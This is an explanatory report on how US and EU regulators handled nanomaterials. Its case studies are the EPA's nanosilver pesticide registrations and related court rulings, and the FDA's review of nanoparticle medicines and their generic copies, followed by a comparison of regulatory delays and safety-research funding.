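In September 2008 the Swiss company HeiQ applied to the EPA to register AGS-20, a silver powder that textile makers can mix into fibres or use to coat finished cloth. The powder consists of silica grains about 1,000 nanometres across that carry silver particles, most of them 1 to 10 nanometres wide. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Conditionally Registers Nanosilver as a New Active Ingredient*, HeiQ filed a "me too" application, which is for a product similar to one already registered. After consulting its scientific panel, the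 EPA made HeiQ reapply with nanosilver as a new active ingredient.

HeiQ had some grounds for its first application. *Pesticide Registration of Nanosilver*, a set of slides on the American approvals, notes that the EPA had "unknowingly registered nanosilver" using toxicity data on silver ions. In its *Pesticide News Story* (2012), the EPA counted seven registered products whose makers acknowledged that they contained nanosilver, and three more that it suspected did. The agency also treated silver differently under chemicals law than under pesticide law, because under chemicals law a smaller particle size did not make a substance new.

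The EPA gave AGS-20 a conditional registration in December 2011. This lets a company sell a pesticide with a new active ingredient while it produces safety data that the EPA still lacks, on several conditions:

- The data are missing only because the company has not had enough time to produce them since the EPA first required them.
- Use in the meantime will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment, taking costs and benefits into account.
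- Use of the pesticide is in the public interest.

In its *Notice of Pesticide* (2011), the EPA gave HeiQ four years to complete a long list of studies. HeiQ had to find out what came off treated cloth and test AGS-20 for harm from skin contact and from 90 days of inhalation, effects on reproduction, and damage to chromosomes. If silver nanoparticles came loose from the product, HeiQ had to test those separately, including their effects on plants, algae and animals living in sediment. The EPA could cancel the registration if HeiQ did not submit the studies, but it allowed for delays because AGS-20 was a "difficult-to-test substance".

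The agency limited silver to 100 milligrams per kilogram of textile when manufacturers mixed AGS-20 into the fibres, and to 20 when they used it as a coating. Workers handling the powder had to wear full-face respirators and could not pour it in the open.

### A toddler chewing on treated cloth

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, challenged the registration in a federal appeals court. The court let the group sue because parents could hardly keep their children away from every treated carpet, jacket or school bus seat. It decided the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, in November 2013, with a majority opinion and a partial dissent (Bybee and Adelman, 2013).

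The EPA had assumed that the person most at risk was a three-year-old who wore treated clothing and chewed on it. No study had measured how much silver a child gets this way. The agency used a laundering experiment instead, reasoning that washing is rougher on cloth than wearing or chewing and would probably release more silver.

It then calculated the margin of exposure, which compares a dose that caused no observed harm with the dose a person is likely to receive:

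margin of exposure = dose with no observed harm / estimated daily dose

The first figure came from mice that swallowed 500 micrograms of nanosilver per kilogram of body weight a day for 28 days without adverse effects. The EPA wanted the child's dose to be more than 1,000 times smaller. It got the 1,000 by multiplying three factors of ten: one because people may be more sensitive than mice, one because some people are more sensitive than others, and one because the data on nanosilver were incomplete.

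The EPA made the following estimates for a child who both wore and chewed the cloth, two for each type of treatment. Doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Treatment | Dose from chewing | Dose through skin | Combined dose | Margin of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coating | 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.21 | 2,400 |
| Coating | 0.47 | 0.027 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Mixed into fibres | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.16 | 3,100 |
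| Mixed into fibres | 0.087 | 0.049 | 0.14 | 3,600 |

The fibres contained five times as much silver as the coated cloth but gave a child a smaller dose because they released less of it. In the worst case, a toddler weighing 15 kilograms would take in 7.5 micrograms of silver a day, which is the amount in about 0.4 grams of coated cloth.

Under the EPA's rule, a margin of 1,000 or less was a concern and required action to reduce the risk. But the agency had written that all the margins exceeded 1,000. NRDC had not noticed the mistake, so the judges raised it and asked both sides to respond.

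The agency replied that the true margin was 1,006. The two doses add up to 0.497, which it had rounded to 0.50, and 500 divided by 0.497 is 1,006. The majority rejected this because the EPA had already rounded both doses to two digits, so their sum could not be accurate to three. A chewing dose reported as 0.47 could be anything from 0.465 to 0.475, and a skin dose of 0.027 anything from 0.0265 to 0.0275, so the margin could be anywhere from about 995 to 1,017.

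The EPA also argued that its assumptions were so cautious that a margin near 1,000 posed no danger. The majority accepted this as a practical point but not as a legal defence, since the agency had written the rule and had to follow it. The court set aside the finding that coated textiles posed no concern and left the rest of the assessment in place. A threshold does little to restrain an agency that can ignore it whenever a result comes close, even though no child is measurably safer at a margin of 1,006 than at 1,000.

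NRDC lost its other two arguments, although they mattered more for safety. It argued that the EPA should have considered infants, who weigh less than toddlers. If a baby of 7.5 kilograms took in as much silver as the toddler, the margin would be only 500. The majority thought a toddler would chew harder and touch more cloth, so the EPA could reasonably choose either age group. In his partial dissent, Adelman objected that the EPA's lawyers had supplied this explanation after the decision, which did not contain it.

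NRDC also wanted the EPA to count nanosilver from other products. The majority excused the agency because nobody had data on whether the other kinds were similar or how people were exposed to them. Adelman argued that without this knowledge the EPA had to refuse, since the law allows a conditional registration only if the agency finds that use will not cause unreasonable harm. He had the better argument for coated cloth, because the margin was already at the limit and even a small extra dose from another product would have pushed it below 1,000.

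### Would the second product replace older silver?

The EPA conditionally registered a second nanosilver product, NSPW-L30SS, in May 2015, six years after its maker, Nanosilva, applied. Companies could add this liquid to plastics as well as textiles, in goods such as toilet seats, combs, mobile phones and nursing uniforms. NRDC, the Center for Food Safety and the International Center for Technology Assessment sued. In May 2017 a unanimous court struck down the whole registration in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, with an opinion by Judge Melloy (2017).

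The case depended on whether registering NSPW was in the public interest. When Congress created this kind of registration in the 1970s, its sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, said it was for "the truly exceptional case", such as a serious pest problem that existing products could not solve. The EPA justified registering NSPW by saying it could reduce the amount of silver entering the environment.

The court accepted two parts of this argument. The EPA had listed 16 conventional silver pesticides that manufacturers could use at much higher rates, and leaching tests suggested that little silver would escape from NSPW. The agency also calculated that nanosilver would have to be 5 to 53 times more toxic than ordinary silver to raise concerns in plastics, and 19 to 190 times more toxic in textiles. The campaigners objected to comparing the products by mass, but the court left the choice of measure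 to the EPA's scientists.

But the product could reduce the total only if manufacturers used it in place of older silver and did not add it to too many goods that had contained none. The EPA had no evidence for either assumption. Its lawyers relied on a 1983 government notice that described the pesticide market as largely saturated. Melloy gave the example of two pieces of plastic furniture, only one of which contains silver. If the maker of the untreated piece adds NSPW and the other maker changes nothing, the total goes up.

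A simple calculation shows what the EPA needed to know. Suppose the older silver releases *r* times as much as NSPW from otherwise identical goods. Each item that switches saves *r* − 1 units of silver, and each newly treated item adds 1 unit. The total falls only if

newly treated items < (*r* − 1) × items that switch

If the older silver releases ten times as much as the new, total release falls as long as there are fewer than nine newly treated items for every item that switches. That condition might well have held, and even rough sales figures could have helped to show it. The court suggested looking at how manufacturers had adopted AGS-20, which had been on the register for more than three years when the EPA approved NSPW. The EPA proposed to collect such evidence after approval, but the court held that it had to establish the public interest before approving NSPW.

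### What happened to the products and the missing data

AGS-20 stayed on the register after the 2013 ruling, but its permitted uses changed. The label in EPA (2013), issued four months before the decision, allowed up to 0.002% silver in coatings and listed sheets, blankets and sleepwear among the uses. In its *Label Amendment* (2016), the EPA approved a limit of 0.0019%, removed those three uses and restricted clothing to "clothing for adults". It gave no reason for the changes, but cutting the silver by 5% would raise the margin of exposure from 1,000 to about 1,050. The restriction to adults is less protective than it sounds, because NRDC had argued that teething babies chew on the shoulders and sleeves of whoever is holding them.

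In its 2016 letter, sent more than four years after the original registration, the EPA told HeiQ that the existing conditions and deadlines still applied. The EPA did not mention which studies it had received. Pomerix's *Heiq Ags-20*, an entry in an unofficial database, lists the registration as active.

In February 2020, EPA proposed to register Polyguard, a textiles-only product containing the same nanosilver as NSPW (EPA, 2020). The silver is held in plastic pellets, which manufacturers melt into synthetic fibres. In its July *Notice of Pesticide* (2020), the agency registered Polyguard without a time limit, at up to 0.003% silver, for uses including socks, sheets and sportswear. EPA said that any nanosilver leaching from the treated textiles was below the limit of detection.

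This was an unconditional registration, which requires enough data to judge the risks but no separate finding that the product is in the public interest, so the EPA never had to show that the nanosilver would replace older silver. Pomerix's *Nspw-l30ss* dates Polyguard's cancellation to 18 January 2022 but gives no reason.

The EPA was slower to deal with the nanosilver it had registered unknowingly. When it opened a review in 2012, it planned to order companies to supply data that August and to receive everything by August 2015 (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA Opens Registration Review Docket for Nanosilver*). It did not issue the orders, which covered 12 products, until 31 August 2019 (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA Lists FIFRA-Registered Products Covered by Generic Data Call-In for Nanosilver*, 2020). A revised plan had set May 2022 for the final decision, less than three years after the orders went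 out (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA Posts Final Work Plan for Nanosilver Registration Review Process*).

The agency has continued to treat different kinds of nanosilver as separate ingredients, with names such as "Nanosilver 002". In 2022 its researchers announced a decision tree for identifying nanoscale pesticides, which may need extra data. National Law Review's *EPA OPP Work Group Reconsidering 100-nm Threshold for Nanomaterials* reports that the pesticide office was also reconsidering whether 100 nanometres was the right cut-off.

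### Predicting how people will use a product

The EPA could control some of the uses it had to predict. It capped the amount of silver in cloth, and HeiQ began selling its powder in sealed packets that dissolve in water, so workers no longer had to handle it loose. The agency could not similarly order manufacturers of untreated furniture to avoid nanosilver, but the law let it attach further conditions to a registration. It could have asked Nanosilva to report which customers were replacing older silver, and made renewal depend on the answer. The EPA would still have needed some evidence at the start, but it would have learned whether its forecast was right.

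Better data on the material would also have made the prediction about toddlers less critical. The EPA included one of the three factors of ten in its target only because the toxicity data were incomplete. If HeiQ's studies had filled the gaps and found no harm at lower doses, the agency could have dropped that factor and set the target at 100. The worst estimate for coated cloth would then have passed by a factor of ten, leaving room for a lighter child or a second source of nanosilver.

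## Medicines built from nanoparticles: testing each product before sale

The EPA let companies sell nanosilver while they were still producing safety studies, but medicines law usually requires the evidence before sale. The maker of a new drug must show in human trials that it is safe and effective for a stated use at a stated dose, and the regulator can refuse approval. Nanoparticle medicines went through this system with little change to the law, and it worked better for them than chemicals or pesticide law did for other nanomaterials. It worked less well when companies began to copy those medicines.

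### How a particle carries a drug

Doxorubicin is an old cancer drug that damages the DNA of dividing cells but can also damage the heart. Doxil, which the FDA approved in 1995, is doxorubicin packed into liposomes, water-filled spheres of fatty molecules. *Beyond Formulation* calls Doxil the first nanoscale medicine the agency approved. The manufacturer fills the liposomes with ammonium sulphate and then adds doxorubicin, which passes through the fatty wall, picks up an electric charge and forms crystals that cannot easily get out. A coating of polyethylene glycol, a polymer that attracts water, keeps immune cells from clearing the liposomes from the blood as quickly.

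The spheres are 70 to 100 nanometres across, too large to pass through most healthy blood vessels but small enough to escape from the leaky vessels of many tumours. In theory, more of the drug should reach the cancer and less should reach the heart. Doxil was less harmful to the heart than ordinary doxorubicin, but the evidence that more of the drug reaches the cancer is mixed. *Anticancer Nanotherapeutics in Clinical Trials* reports that Doxil was no more effective than ordinary doxorubicin against metastatic breast cancer, possibly because leaky vessels matter little in many human tumours.

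Abraxane solves a different problem, which is that its drug, paclitaxel, hardly dissolves in water. The older version came in a solvent based on castor oil that can cause severe allergic reactions. Abraxane replaces the solvent with albumin, the most common protein in blood plasma, which forms particles with the drug about 130 nanometres wide. In the trial that supported its American approval in 2005, tumours shrank in 33% of women with metastatic breast cancer who received Abraxane, compared with 19% of those on the older version. But the women on Abraxane also received nearly 50% more of the drug, because they could tolerate a higher dose without the solvent. The trial therefore could not show whether the particle or the higher dose caused the better result, and the FDA did not need to know this to approve the product at that dose.

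The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 carry genetic instructions for making a viral protein. Enzymes in the body would quickly destroy bare mRNA, so the manufacturers wrap it in lipid (fatty) nanoparticles. A cell takes in the particle and encloses it in a small compartment, which turns acidic. The acid gives one of the lipids a positive charge, and that lipid disrupts the compartment's wall. The mRNA then escapes into the cell, which starts making the protein.

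### A cancer approval in two stages

In 1999 the FDA approved Doxil for ovarian cancer that no longer responded to platinum drugs, the standard treatment. It granted accelerated approval based on how often tumours shrank in trials without a comparison group. The company could sell the product while it gathered further evidence, as HeiQ could with its silver powder.

The larger trial compared Doxil with topotecan, another drug for ovarian cancer that has come back. According to *An overview of randomized phase III clinical trials of cancer nanomedicines*, Gordon and colleagues enrolled 474 women, and the main outcome was time to progression, meaning how long the cancer took to grow again.

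| | Doxil | Topotecan |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 239 | 235 |
| Dose | 50, once every 4 weeks | 1.5 a day for 5 days, every 3 weeks |
| Infusions in 12 weeks | 3 | 20 |
| Median time to progression | 4.1 months | 4.2 months |
| Women whose tumours shrank | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Median survival | 14.4 months | 13.7 months |
| Severe shortage of infection-fighting white cells | about 1 in 8 | about 3 in 4 |
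| Hand-foot syndrome | about half | about 1% |

When the researchers presented the results, Oncology NEWS International's *Similar Efficacy for Topotecan and Liposomal Doxorubicin for Relapsed Ovarian Cancer* reported that the two drugs were equally effective but had different side effects. Doxil's main drawback was hand-foot syndrome, a painful reddening and peeling of the palms and soles, but women taking it made far fewer hospital visits and had less risk of dangerous infection. The FDA gave Doxil full approval in 2005, according to Pisano, Cecere and colleagues' *Clinical Trials with Pegylated Liposomal Doxorubicin in the Treatment of Ovarian Cancer* (2013).

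### Side effects that trials miss

A trial can miss a rare side effect simply because it has too few participants. If none of *n* people suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate a trial would see no cases about 5% of the time:

(1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ ≈ *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05

For the 239 women on Doxil, this upper limit is about 1 in 80. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects from doctors, patients and companies after a medicine goes on sale. *A real-world analysis of FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) events* uses such reports to compare liposomal with ordinary doxorubicin. Its measure is the reporting odds ratio:

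(reports on the drug that mention the effect / reports on the drug that do not) ÷ (the same fraction for other drugs)

The ratio for hand-foot syndrome was noticeably higher for Doxil than for ordinary doxorubicin, which fits the trial results. The ratio does not measure a patient's risk, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

The COVID-19 vaccines needed evidence both from trials before release and from monitoring afterwards. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 43,000 people either their vaccine or a placebo, and counted 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. As the groups were almost the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The trial did not detect that the vaccine can occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. Health agencies found this in 2021, after millions of people had received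 the vaccine.

In 2025 the FDA had the makers of both mRNA vaccines add to their labels an estimate of about 27 cases of myocarditis or a related inflammation per million doses in males aged 12 to 24. If all of the roughly 22,000 people in the vaccine group of Pfizer's trial had been males of that age, two doses each would have produced about one case at that rate. In August 2025 the agency also limited its approvals of these vaccines to people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that raises their risk from COVID-19. It could do this because it approves a medicine for particular groups and can change its decision for one group without banning the product.

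### When the copy has the same ingredients

A company that copies an ordinary pill does not have to repeat the original trials, but it must use the same active ingredient and show that the copy is bioequivalent. This usually means showing that the copy produces nearly the same drug levels in volunteers' blood. The company compares the copy with the original on peak level and total exposure over time, and the 90% confidence interval for each ratio of copy to original must lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

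This test is valid only if equal levels in the blood mean equal effects, which may not be true for nanoparticles. Suppose two liposomal products each put 100 units of doxorubicin into the blood. In the first, 99 units are inside liposomes and 1 is free, while in the second, 95 are inside and 5 are free. The second product exposes the patient to five times as much free drug. Even if the amounts of free drug were also equal, one product's particles might deliver more drug to the tumour and the other's more to the liver.

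In 2012, during a shortage of Doxil, the FDA temporarily allowed imports of Lipodox, a copy made by the Indian company Sun Pharma. It approved the copy in February 2013. In *Lipodox® (generic doxorubicin hydrochloride liposome injection)* (Burade, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2017), Sun's own researchers reported that the copy and the original shrank tumours in mice equally well and produced equivalent blood levels.

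The evidence from patients was less clear. Doctors compared 40 women with recurrent ovarian cancer who received Lipodox with 120 similar women who had received Doxil. Among those whose response they could assess, tumours shrank in 1 of 23 on Lipodox and 20 of 111 on Doxil. This was weak evidence that Lipodox was worse, though a good reason to run a proper trial. If the true response rate on Lipodox were the same 18% as on Doxil, about 1 in 16 groups of 23 women would still have one response or none. Seventeen of the 40 women also switched to Doxil, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

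Similar names added to the confusion. Lipo-Dox, a Taiwanese product, has different lipids from Doxil and stays in the body longer. At least one article about the American shortage cited a trial of Lipo-Dox as evidence on Lipodox, a different product.

Other copies have done well in randomised studies. *A multicenter randomized trials to compare the bioequivalence and safety* describes a study in which 48 women with breast cancer were due to receive another generic liposomal doxorubicin and Caelyx, the European name for Doxil, about a month apart and in random order. Researchers took 17 blood samples in each period. Free and encapsulated drug both met the 80% to 125% standard, and side effects were about equally common. *Tolerance, Variability and Pharmacokinetics of Albumin-Bound Paclitaxel in Chinese Breast Cancer Patients* reports similar results for three copies of Abraxane. So manufacturers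 can copy these particles closely. But these studies do not directly compare how well the products treat cancer, because when a patient receives both a month apart, nobody can tell which one shrank her tumour.

### Iron for kidney patients

Injected iron is the most striking evidence that a copy can behave differently from the original medicine. Many people on dialysis are anaemic and need iron, but a large dose of free iron in the blood can damage tissue. Manufacturers therefore make nanoparticles with an iron core and a carbohydrate shell. Scavenger cells swallow the particles and release the iron gradually, at a rate that depends on the particles' size and surface.

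In 2011 seven Spanish dialysis centres switched from the original brand of iron sucrose to a generic to save money, then switched back in June 2012 because prices had changed. *Efficiency of Original versus Generic Intravenous Iron Formulations in Patients on Haemodialysis* (Agüera, Martin-Malo and colleagues, 2015) compared 342 patients before and after the switch back. Average haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was 11.6 grams per decilitre in both periods, but patients needed 52.8 milligrams of iron a week with the generic and 34.7 with the original. With the original, they also needed about 12% less of the hormone-like drug that stimulates red blood cell production, and their iron stores rose despite the lower iron dose.

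Every patient switched at the same time, so some other change in care could have contributed. Iron left over from the generic period might also have reduced the need for more at first, but it is harder for leftover iron to explain a difference that lasted a year. If the generic was responsible, patients had been getting about 50% more iron for the same result.

In March 2011, the US FDA approved a generic version of another iron product, Ferrlecit, based partly on matching blood levels in healthy volunteers. The agency later sought new research because of suggestions that generic iron products might release more free iron, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in medicines regulation. The FDA gave the University of Maryland $1.5 million for a study that included a trial in 48 volunteers, as Ceraul reported in *SOP Faculty Receive $1.5 Million from the FDA to Study Iron Medications*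 (2015).

FDA scientists also compared the products themselves. Sun, Rouse and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Evaluation of U.S. Brand and Generic Intravenous Sodium Ferric Gluconate Complex*, found the same iron content and similar particles, 10.5 to 12.8 nanometres across. The particles differed slightly in how fast they sank in a centrifuge and, by one method, in molecular weight, but these differences had no effect in separate studies on cells and rats. The results are reassuring about one generic, although several tests used only a single batch of it. They do not contradict the Spanish result, because the two generics contained different iron compounds and came from different manufacturers.

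### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Drug Products, Including Biological Products, that Contain Nanomaterials* (2022) sets out what companies should submit. It is guidance, so companies can propose another way of meeting the law. The FDA has no legal definition of a nanomaterial. It asks whether a material was engineered to have a dimension or structure of about 1 to 100 nanometres, or to have properties that depend on its size, where that size is up to 1,000 nanometres. It chose the higher limit because size can still affect safety or performance above 100 nanometres, and a strict cut-off there would exclude Abraxane.

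The FDA recommends that companies report the material's chemical composition, average particle size, range of sizes, shape and stability. They should measure the most important properties with more than one method, since different instruments can give different sizes. The agency also warns that nanoparticles can pass through a laboratory filter and look as if they have dissolved. Animal tests should use the same material that patients will receive, made in a reproducible way. Companies should keep samples of every batch, because a larger factory or a new process can change the particles. The FDA's product review therefore also depends on good testing of the material, including details that many of the OECD's dossiers lacked.

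A company that wants to rely on the evidence for an existing drug faces requirements that increase with the risk of a different effect:

- **Low risk:** particles that fall apart immediately in the body. Matching blood levels may be enough.
- **Medium risk:** injected particles that circulate through the body but do not target a particular tissue.
- **High risk:** particles injected into a vein and designed to target a tissue, especially if their release of the drug is hard to predict.

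For the medium and high categories, the company may have to compare the drugs' effects as well as their levels, and in some cases run new trials of safety and effectiveness. A company copying an injected nanoparticle medicine should compare at least three batches of its product with three of the original, and measure free and particle-bound drug separately. The agency writes further advice for individual products, including liposomal doxorubicin and Ferrlecit.

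Some nanomaterials get less scrutiny. If people have already taken a common inactive ingredient, such as a pigment, by the same route and in similar amounts, the company need only describe the ingredient's function and specification. The guidance also excludes particles that are nanoscale only by accident. Most American sunscreens follow a general rule for non-prescription drugs, so they do not need individual approval. FDA only encourages their makers to consider the guidance.

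Generic copies remained the main unresolved issue. In August 2025 FDA approved the first American generics of iron sucrose, the compound in the Spanish study. It also had to decide what the active ingredient of an iron medicine is, since a generic must contain the same one. Manufacturers have more freedom to change the carbohydrate shell if the active ingredient is only the iron core than if it is the whole particle. Replying to a petition filed in 2021, FDA said it would revise its advice on the relevant products to reflect its conclusion.

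### Why other nanomaterials were harder to judge

A medicine's label states who should take it, how and in what amount. The FDA's reviewers knew how much Doxil a woman would receive, whereas the EPA had to estimate how much silver a toddler would suck out of a shirt. A supplier of carbon nanotubes may not know all the products that will contain its powder.

Drug reviewers could also weigh harm against a measured benefit. A woman with ovarian cancer may accept sore hands if the alternative is a greater risk of infection, but whiter sweets or less smelly socks would not justify that harm. Sunscreen is closer to a medicine in this respect, because it protects against burns and skin cancer.

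Drug companies pay for expensive trials because patents and other exclusive rights let them charge high prices for years if the product succeeds. A nanotube producer has much less reason to pay for a long inhalation study that might help its competitors just as much. Drug companies also cannot avoid the expense, because they may not sell a new drug until the regulator has approved it. American chemicals law, by contrast, required no review of nanoscale versions of listed substances. Europe's approved lists for food additives and sunscreen filters came closer to medicines law, but they did not require trials in people to show a benefit.

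Even the review of medicines concentrates on the patient. The FDA's guidance does not cover the safety of workers who make the particles, and the agency decides case by case whether a company must assess what happens when the particles reach the environment.

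## What the cases have in common, and how the record has been judged

Only one of the seven cases, medicines, had a strict review in place before the first nanoscale product arrived. The delays in this table run from an early public warning to the first binding rule aimed at the nanoscale form. Other starting dates are defensible and would change some of the delays by several years.

| Case | What was tested | Who had to produce the data | Could officials refuse sale? | Years from warning to binding rule | Outcome |
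|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Nothing new | Nobody | No | France 11 (2002–2013), US 15 (2002–2017), Britain never | Few replies, then compulsory reporting in some countries |
| OECD programme | Materials | Volunteer sponsors | No | 15 to the first nanomaterial guideline (2002–2017) | Hundreds of studies, slow progress on the tests |
| Chemicals law | Materials | EU: companies. US: often nobody | EU: if unregistered. US: new substances only | EU 18 (2002–2020), US none for substances already listed | A duty to supply data in the EU, which many companies were slow to meet |
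| Carbon nanotubes | Materials | Nobody at first | US: yes | US 8 (2002–2010), EU 24 (2002–2026) | Hazard of straight tubes found early, tangled tubes still uncertain |
| Titanium dioxide | Each use | Companies for sunscreen and food, nobody for dust | Sunscreen and food: yes. Dust: no | EU cosmetics 23 (1990–2013), US workplaces none | Lotions allowed, food use banned in the EU, dust classification annulled |
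| Nanosilver | Individual products | The company, partly after approval | Yes | 5 (2006–2011) | Courts struck down one approval and part of another |
| Medicines | Individual products, in people | The company, before sale | Yes | 0, as the rule came first | Benefits and common harms measured, copies harder to judge |

Regulators acted soonest where companies already needed permission to sell. The EPA could set conditions for nanosilver within about five years because silver that kills microbes is legally a pesticide. Regulating nanotubes took eight years in the United States, where the agency had decided that they were new chemicals. Kessler dates the EPA's first general rules on nanotubes to September 2010. Where companies needed no such permission, officials first had to obtain the power to ask questions, which took 11 years or more.

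The comparison is imperfect because a drug reviewer looks at one expensive product at a time, while chemicals law covers thousands of cheap ones. The power to refuse a sale also did not guarantee good data, since the EPA had that power over nanosilver and approved it with important studies missing. Reviewers who judged a single product still had to know a lot about the particle in it, such as the crystal form in a sunscreen or the size of a liposome.

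### Were earlier lessons heeded?

In 2001 the EU's European Environment Agency drew 12 lessons from 14 past hazards, including asbestos and "mad cow" disease. In *Nanotechnology — early lessons from early warnings* (2013), written for the same agency, Hansen, Maynard and colleagues examined whether anyone had applied those lessons to nanomaterials. They graded a set of European scientific reports and several EU laws on each lesson, reserving the top grade for those with a strategy to deal with it.

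Nearly all the reports discussed scientific uncertainty at length. But no report or law earned the top grade on any lesson, and none addressed whether something other than a nanomaterial could do the same job. The group gave some credit to the EU's rules on cosmetics and biocides, which require companies to supply safety data. Overall, it judged that governments had asked critical questions earlier than with previous technologies but had then been slow to act on the answers. It dated the first signs of harm to 1990, when researchers reported that particles of titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide 20 to 30 nanometres across inflamed rats' lungs far more than particles 250 to 500 nanometres across. Twenty years later, many governments were still calling for more research instead of acting.

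The delays in the table partly support this. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues cite a 1977 analysis of 45 public alarms over technology, which found that institutions took one or two decades on average to deal with the problem. Binding rules for nanomaterials other than medicines took between 5 and 24 years, so governments were about as slow as usual. But toxicologists were testing nanotubes before factories made them in bulk, whereas for some of the agency's 14 hazards more than a century passed between the first report of harm and effective action.

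One of the group's forecasts was also largely accurate. The group feared that the EU would overlook nanomaterials in its 2012 review of chemicals law, and noted that the next formal opportunity to address them would not come before 2019. The Commission adopted changes covering nanomaterials in December 2018.

The weak point of this approach is the choice of cases. The agency's 14 hazards had all proved real, and Hansen, Maynard and colleagues accept that such cases, which they call plausible worst cases, may not be typical of new technologies. A list of warnings that came true cannot show how often early warnings are wrong, and at least one warning about nanotechnology, that sunscreen particles would pass through healthy skin, looks wrong so far. Acting on every early warning would also have drawbacks, and the agency's method gives no way to estimate them.

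### The influence of old statutes

The political scientist Christopher Bosso (2016) put more weight on the law itself. In *Settling into the midstream?*, a review of nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology, he pointed out that Congress passed most of America's main environmental laws between 1969 and 1976 and has seldom updated them. Court rulings, office routines and the fixed positions of industry and campaigners then built up around those laws. He argued that by the time nanomaterials arrived, officials understood the materials' risks through categories designed for chemicals. Political scientists call this path dependence, meaning that an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt.

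Silver supports his argument, since the same particle could be a new ingredient under pesticide law and an old substance under chemicals law.

Bosso also concluded that fundamental reform was unlikely without a perceived crisis, like the ones that followed Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* or the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The evidence is mixed. Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act with surprising ease as he was finishing the paper, and the EU rewrote the annexes of its chemicals law. No disaster prompted either change. Legislators could evidently improve the old laws without a crisis, but the American amendments did not change the definition of a substance, the part that mattered most for nanomaterials.

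### Whether "nanotechnology" was the right thing to worry about

Bosso expected people to stop talking about "nano" once products reached the market, because a particle that kills bacteria is a pesticide problem and one that carries a medicine is a drug problem. Experience led a Greenpeace campaigner to a similar view. In *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), Hilary Sutcliffe, who runs the consultancy SocietyInside, quotes him as wishing his side had worried less about the "ology" and more about which materials were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. Sutcliffe adds that the 100-nanometre cut-off is a very poor predictor of risk.

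Ten years is a fair estimate for European chemicals law. The European Parliament asked for a definition of nanomaterials in 2009, and companies did not have to supply data based on one until 2020. The remark fits nanotubes less well. Toxicologists suspected them because of their shape and had good evidence by 2008, yet the EU's cancer classification did not apply until 18 years later. The category also did some good by attracting money for safety research and giving governments a reason to set up the OECD programme.

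Regulators who dropped "nano" as a category would still have many different materials to assess. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues cited an estimate that single-walled nanotubes could come in 50,000 variants, depending on their structure, length, coating and method of manufacture, and doubted that regulators could assess such materials case by case. Most of the variants will never be sold, but regulators would still need some way of grouping them.

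### The price of missing data

Fadeel and Sayre were more concerned in 2023 with the shortage of data that regulators would accept. Sayre complained that companies had promised such data and hardly ever delivered it, which fits the rows of the table where nobody had a duty to produce any. Rasmussen and colleagues, who include Sayre, judged the record more favourably overall in 2025. They saw major progress in definitions, test methods and exposure models, and listed the lack of hazard data among the remaining gaps. Their judgement is reasonable for the methods, but companies had still barely used those methods for nanotubes.

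The shortage can hurt industry as well as the public. Rasmussen and colleagues describe an EPA decision on new multi-walled nanotubes for car batteries. The agency had no long-term study of those tubes, so it used the results for MWCNT-7, the straight Japanese nanotube that caused lung cancer in rats. It estimated 2.0 to 6.8 extra cancers per million people, above its limit of 1 per million, so it required enclosed processes that release no nanotubes into workplace air. Such processes are expensive in a large battery factory.

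If risk rises in proportion to a tube's potency, a tube less than about one-seventh as potent as MWCNT-7 would have met the limit even on the highest estimate:

1 / 6.8 ≈ 0.15

The battery tubes may well have been that much safer, since MWCNT-7 is the most potent nanotube in the published inhalation studies, but nobody could show that they were. The evidence on aquatic life was also incomplete. Rasmussen and colleagues found no single nanotube with a full set of acceptable tests on fish, algae, and water fleas or similar animals. The EPA has usually banned releases of nanotubes into American waters.

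Premarket review made missing data a disadvantage for companies, contrary to the usual view that they gain from ignorance. A company with no data faced restrictions based on the worst material anyone had tested, whereas under a voluntary scheme it could keep selling.

Better data would not settle every dispute. Fadeel pointed out that no material is risk-free, and that society should help toxicologists and regulators decide what is "safe enough". Sayre wanted that decision to account for the risk of going without a useful material, such as one that makes electric cars cheaper.

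### What the United States spent on safety research

The US government's nanotechnology budget for 2010 was about $1.78 billion, and Kessler reports that about 5% of it went to environmental, health and safety research. That matches the official figure of $91.6 million quoted by Bosso, up from $34.8 million in 2005. Officials called this a tripling, but the figure grew by a factor of about 2.6. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), agencies spent more than $1.3 billion on such research between 2005 and 2021, or roughly $76 million a year.

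Critics disputed what the government counted as risk research. For 2006 it reported $37.7 million of research aimed mainly at risks. In 2008 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, checked the 119 projects behind that figure and found that 22 of them, with about 18% of the money, were mainly about something else, in many cases using nanotechnology to detect hazards or clean up pollution. Without those 22 projects, the total is about $31 million. The Woodrow Wilson Center's nanotechnology project counted only research that it judged highly relevant to risk, and got $13 million. A strict count can also be too low, because a better microscope helps toxicologists even if it was invented for something else. Still, the auditors' objection is hard to answer, since research on cleaning up pollution with iron nanoparticles does not show whether the iron is safe.

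The NNI also had a conflict of interest, because its job was both to promote nanotechnology and to coordinate research into its dangers. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund told Congress in 2007 that the conflict was slowing and compromising the safety work (quoted in Hansen, Maynard and colleagues). In 2012 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for separate management and budgets for the two tasks.

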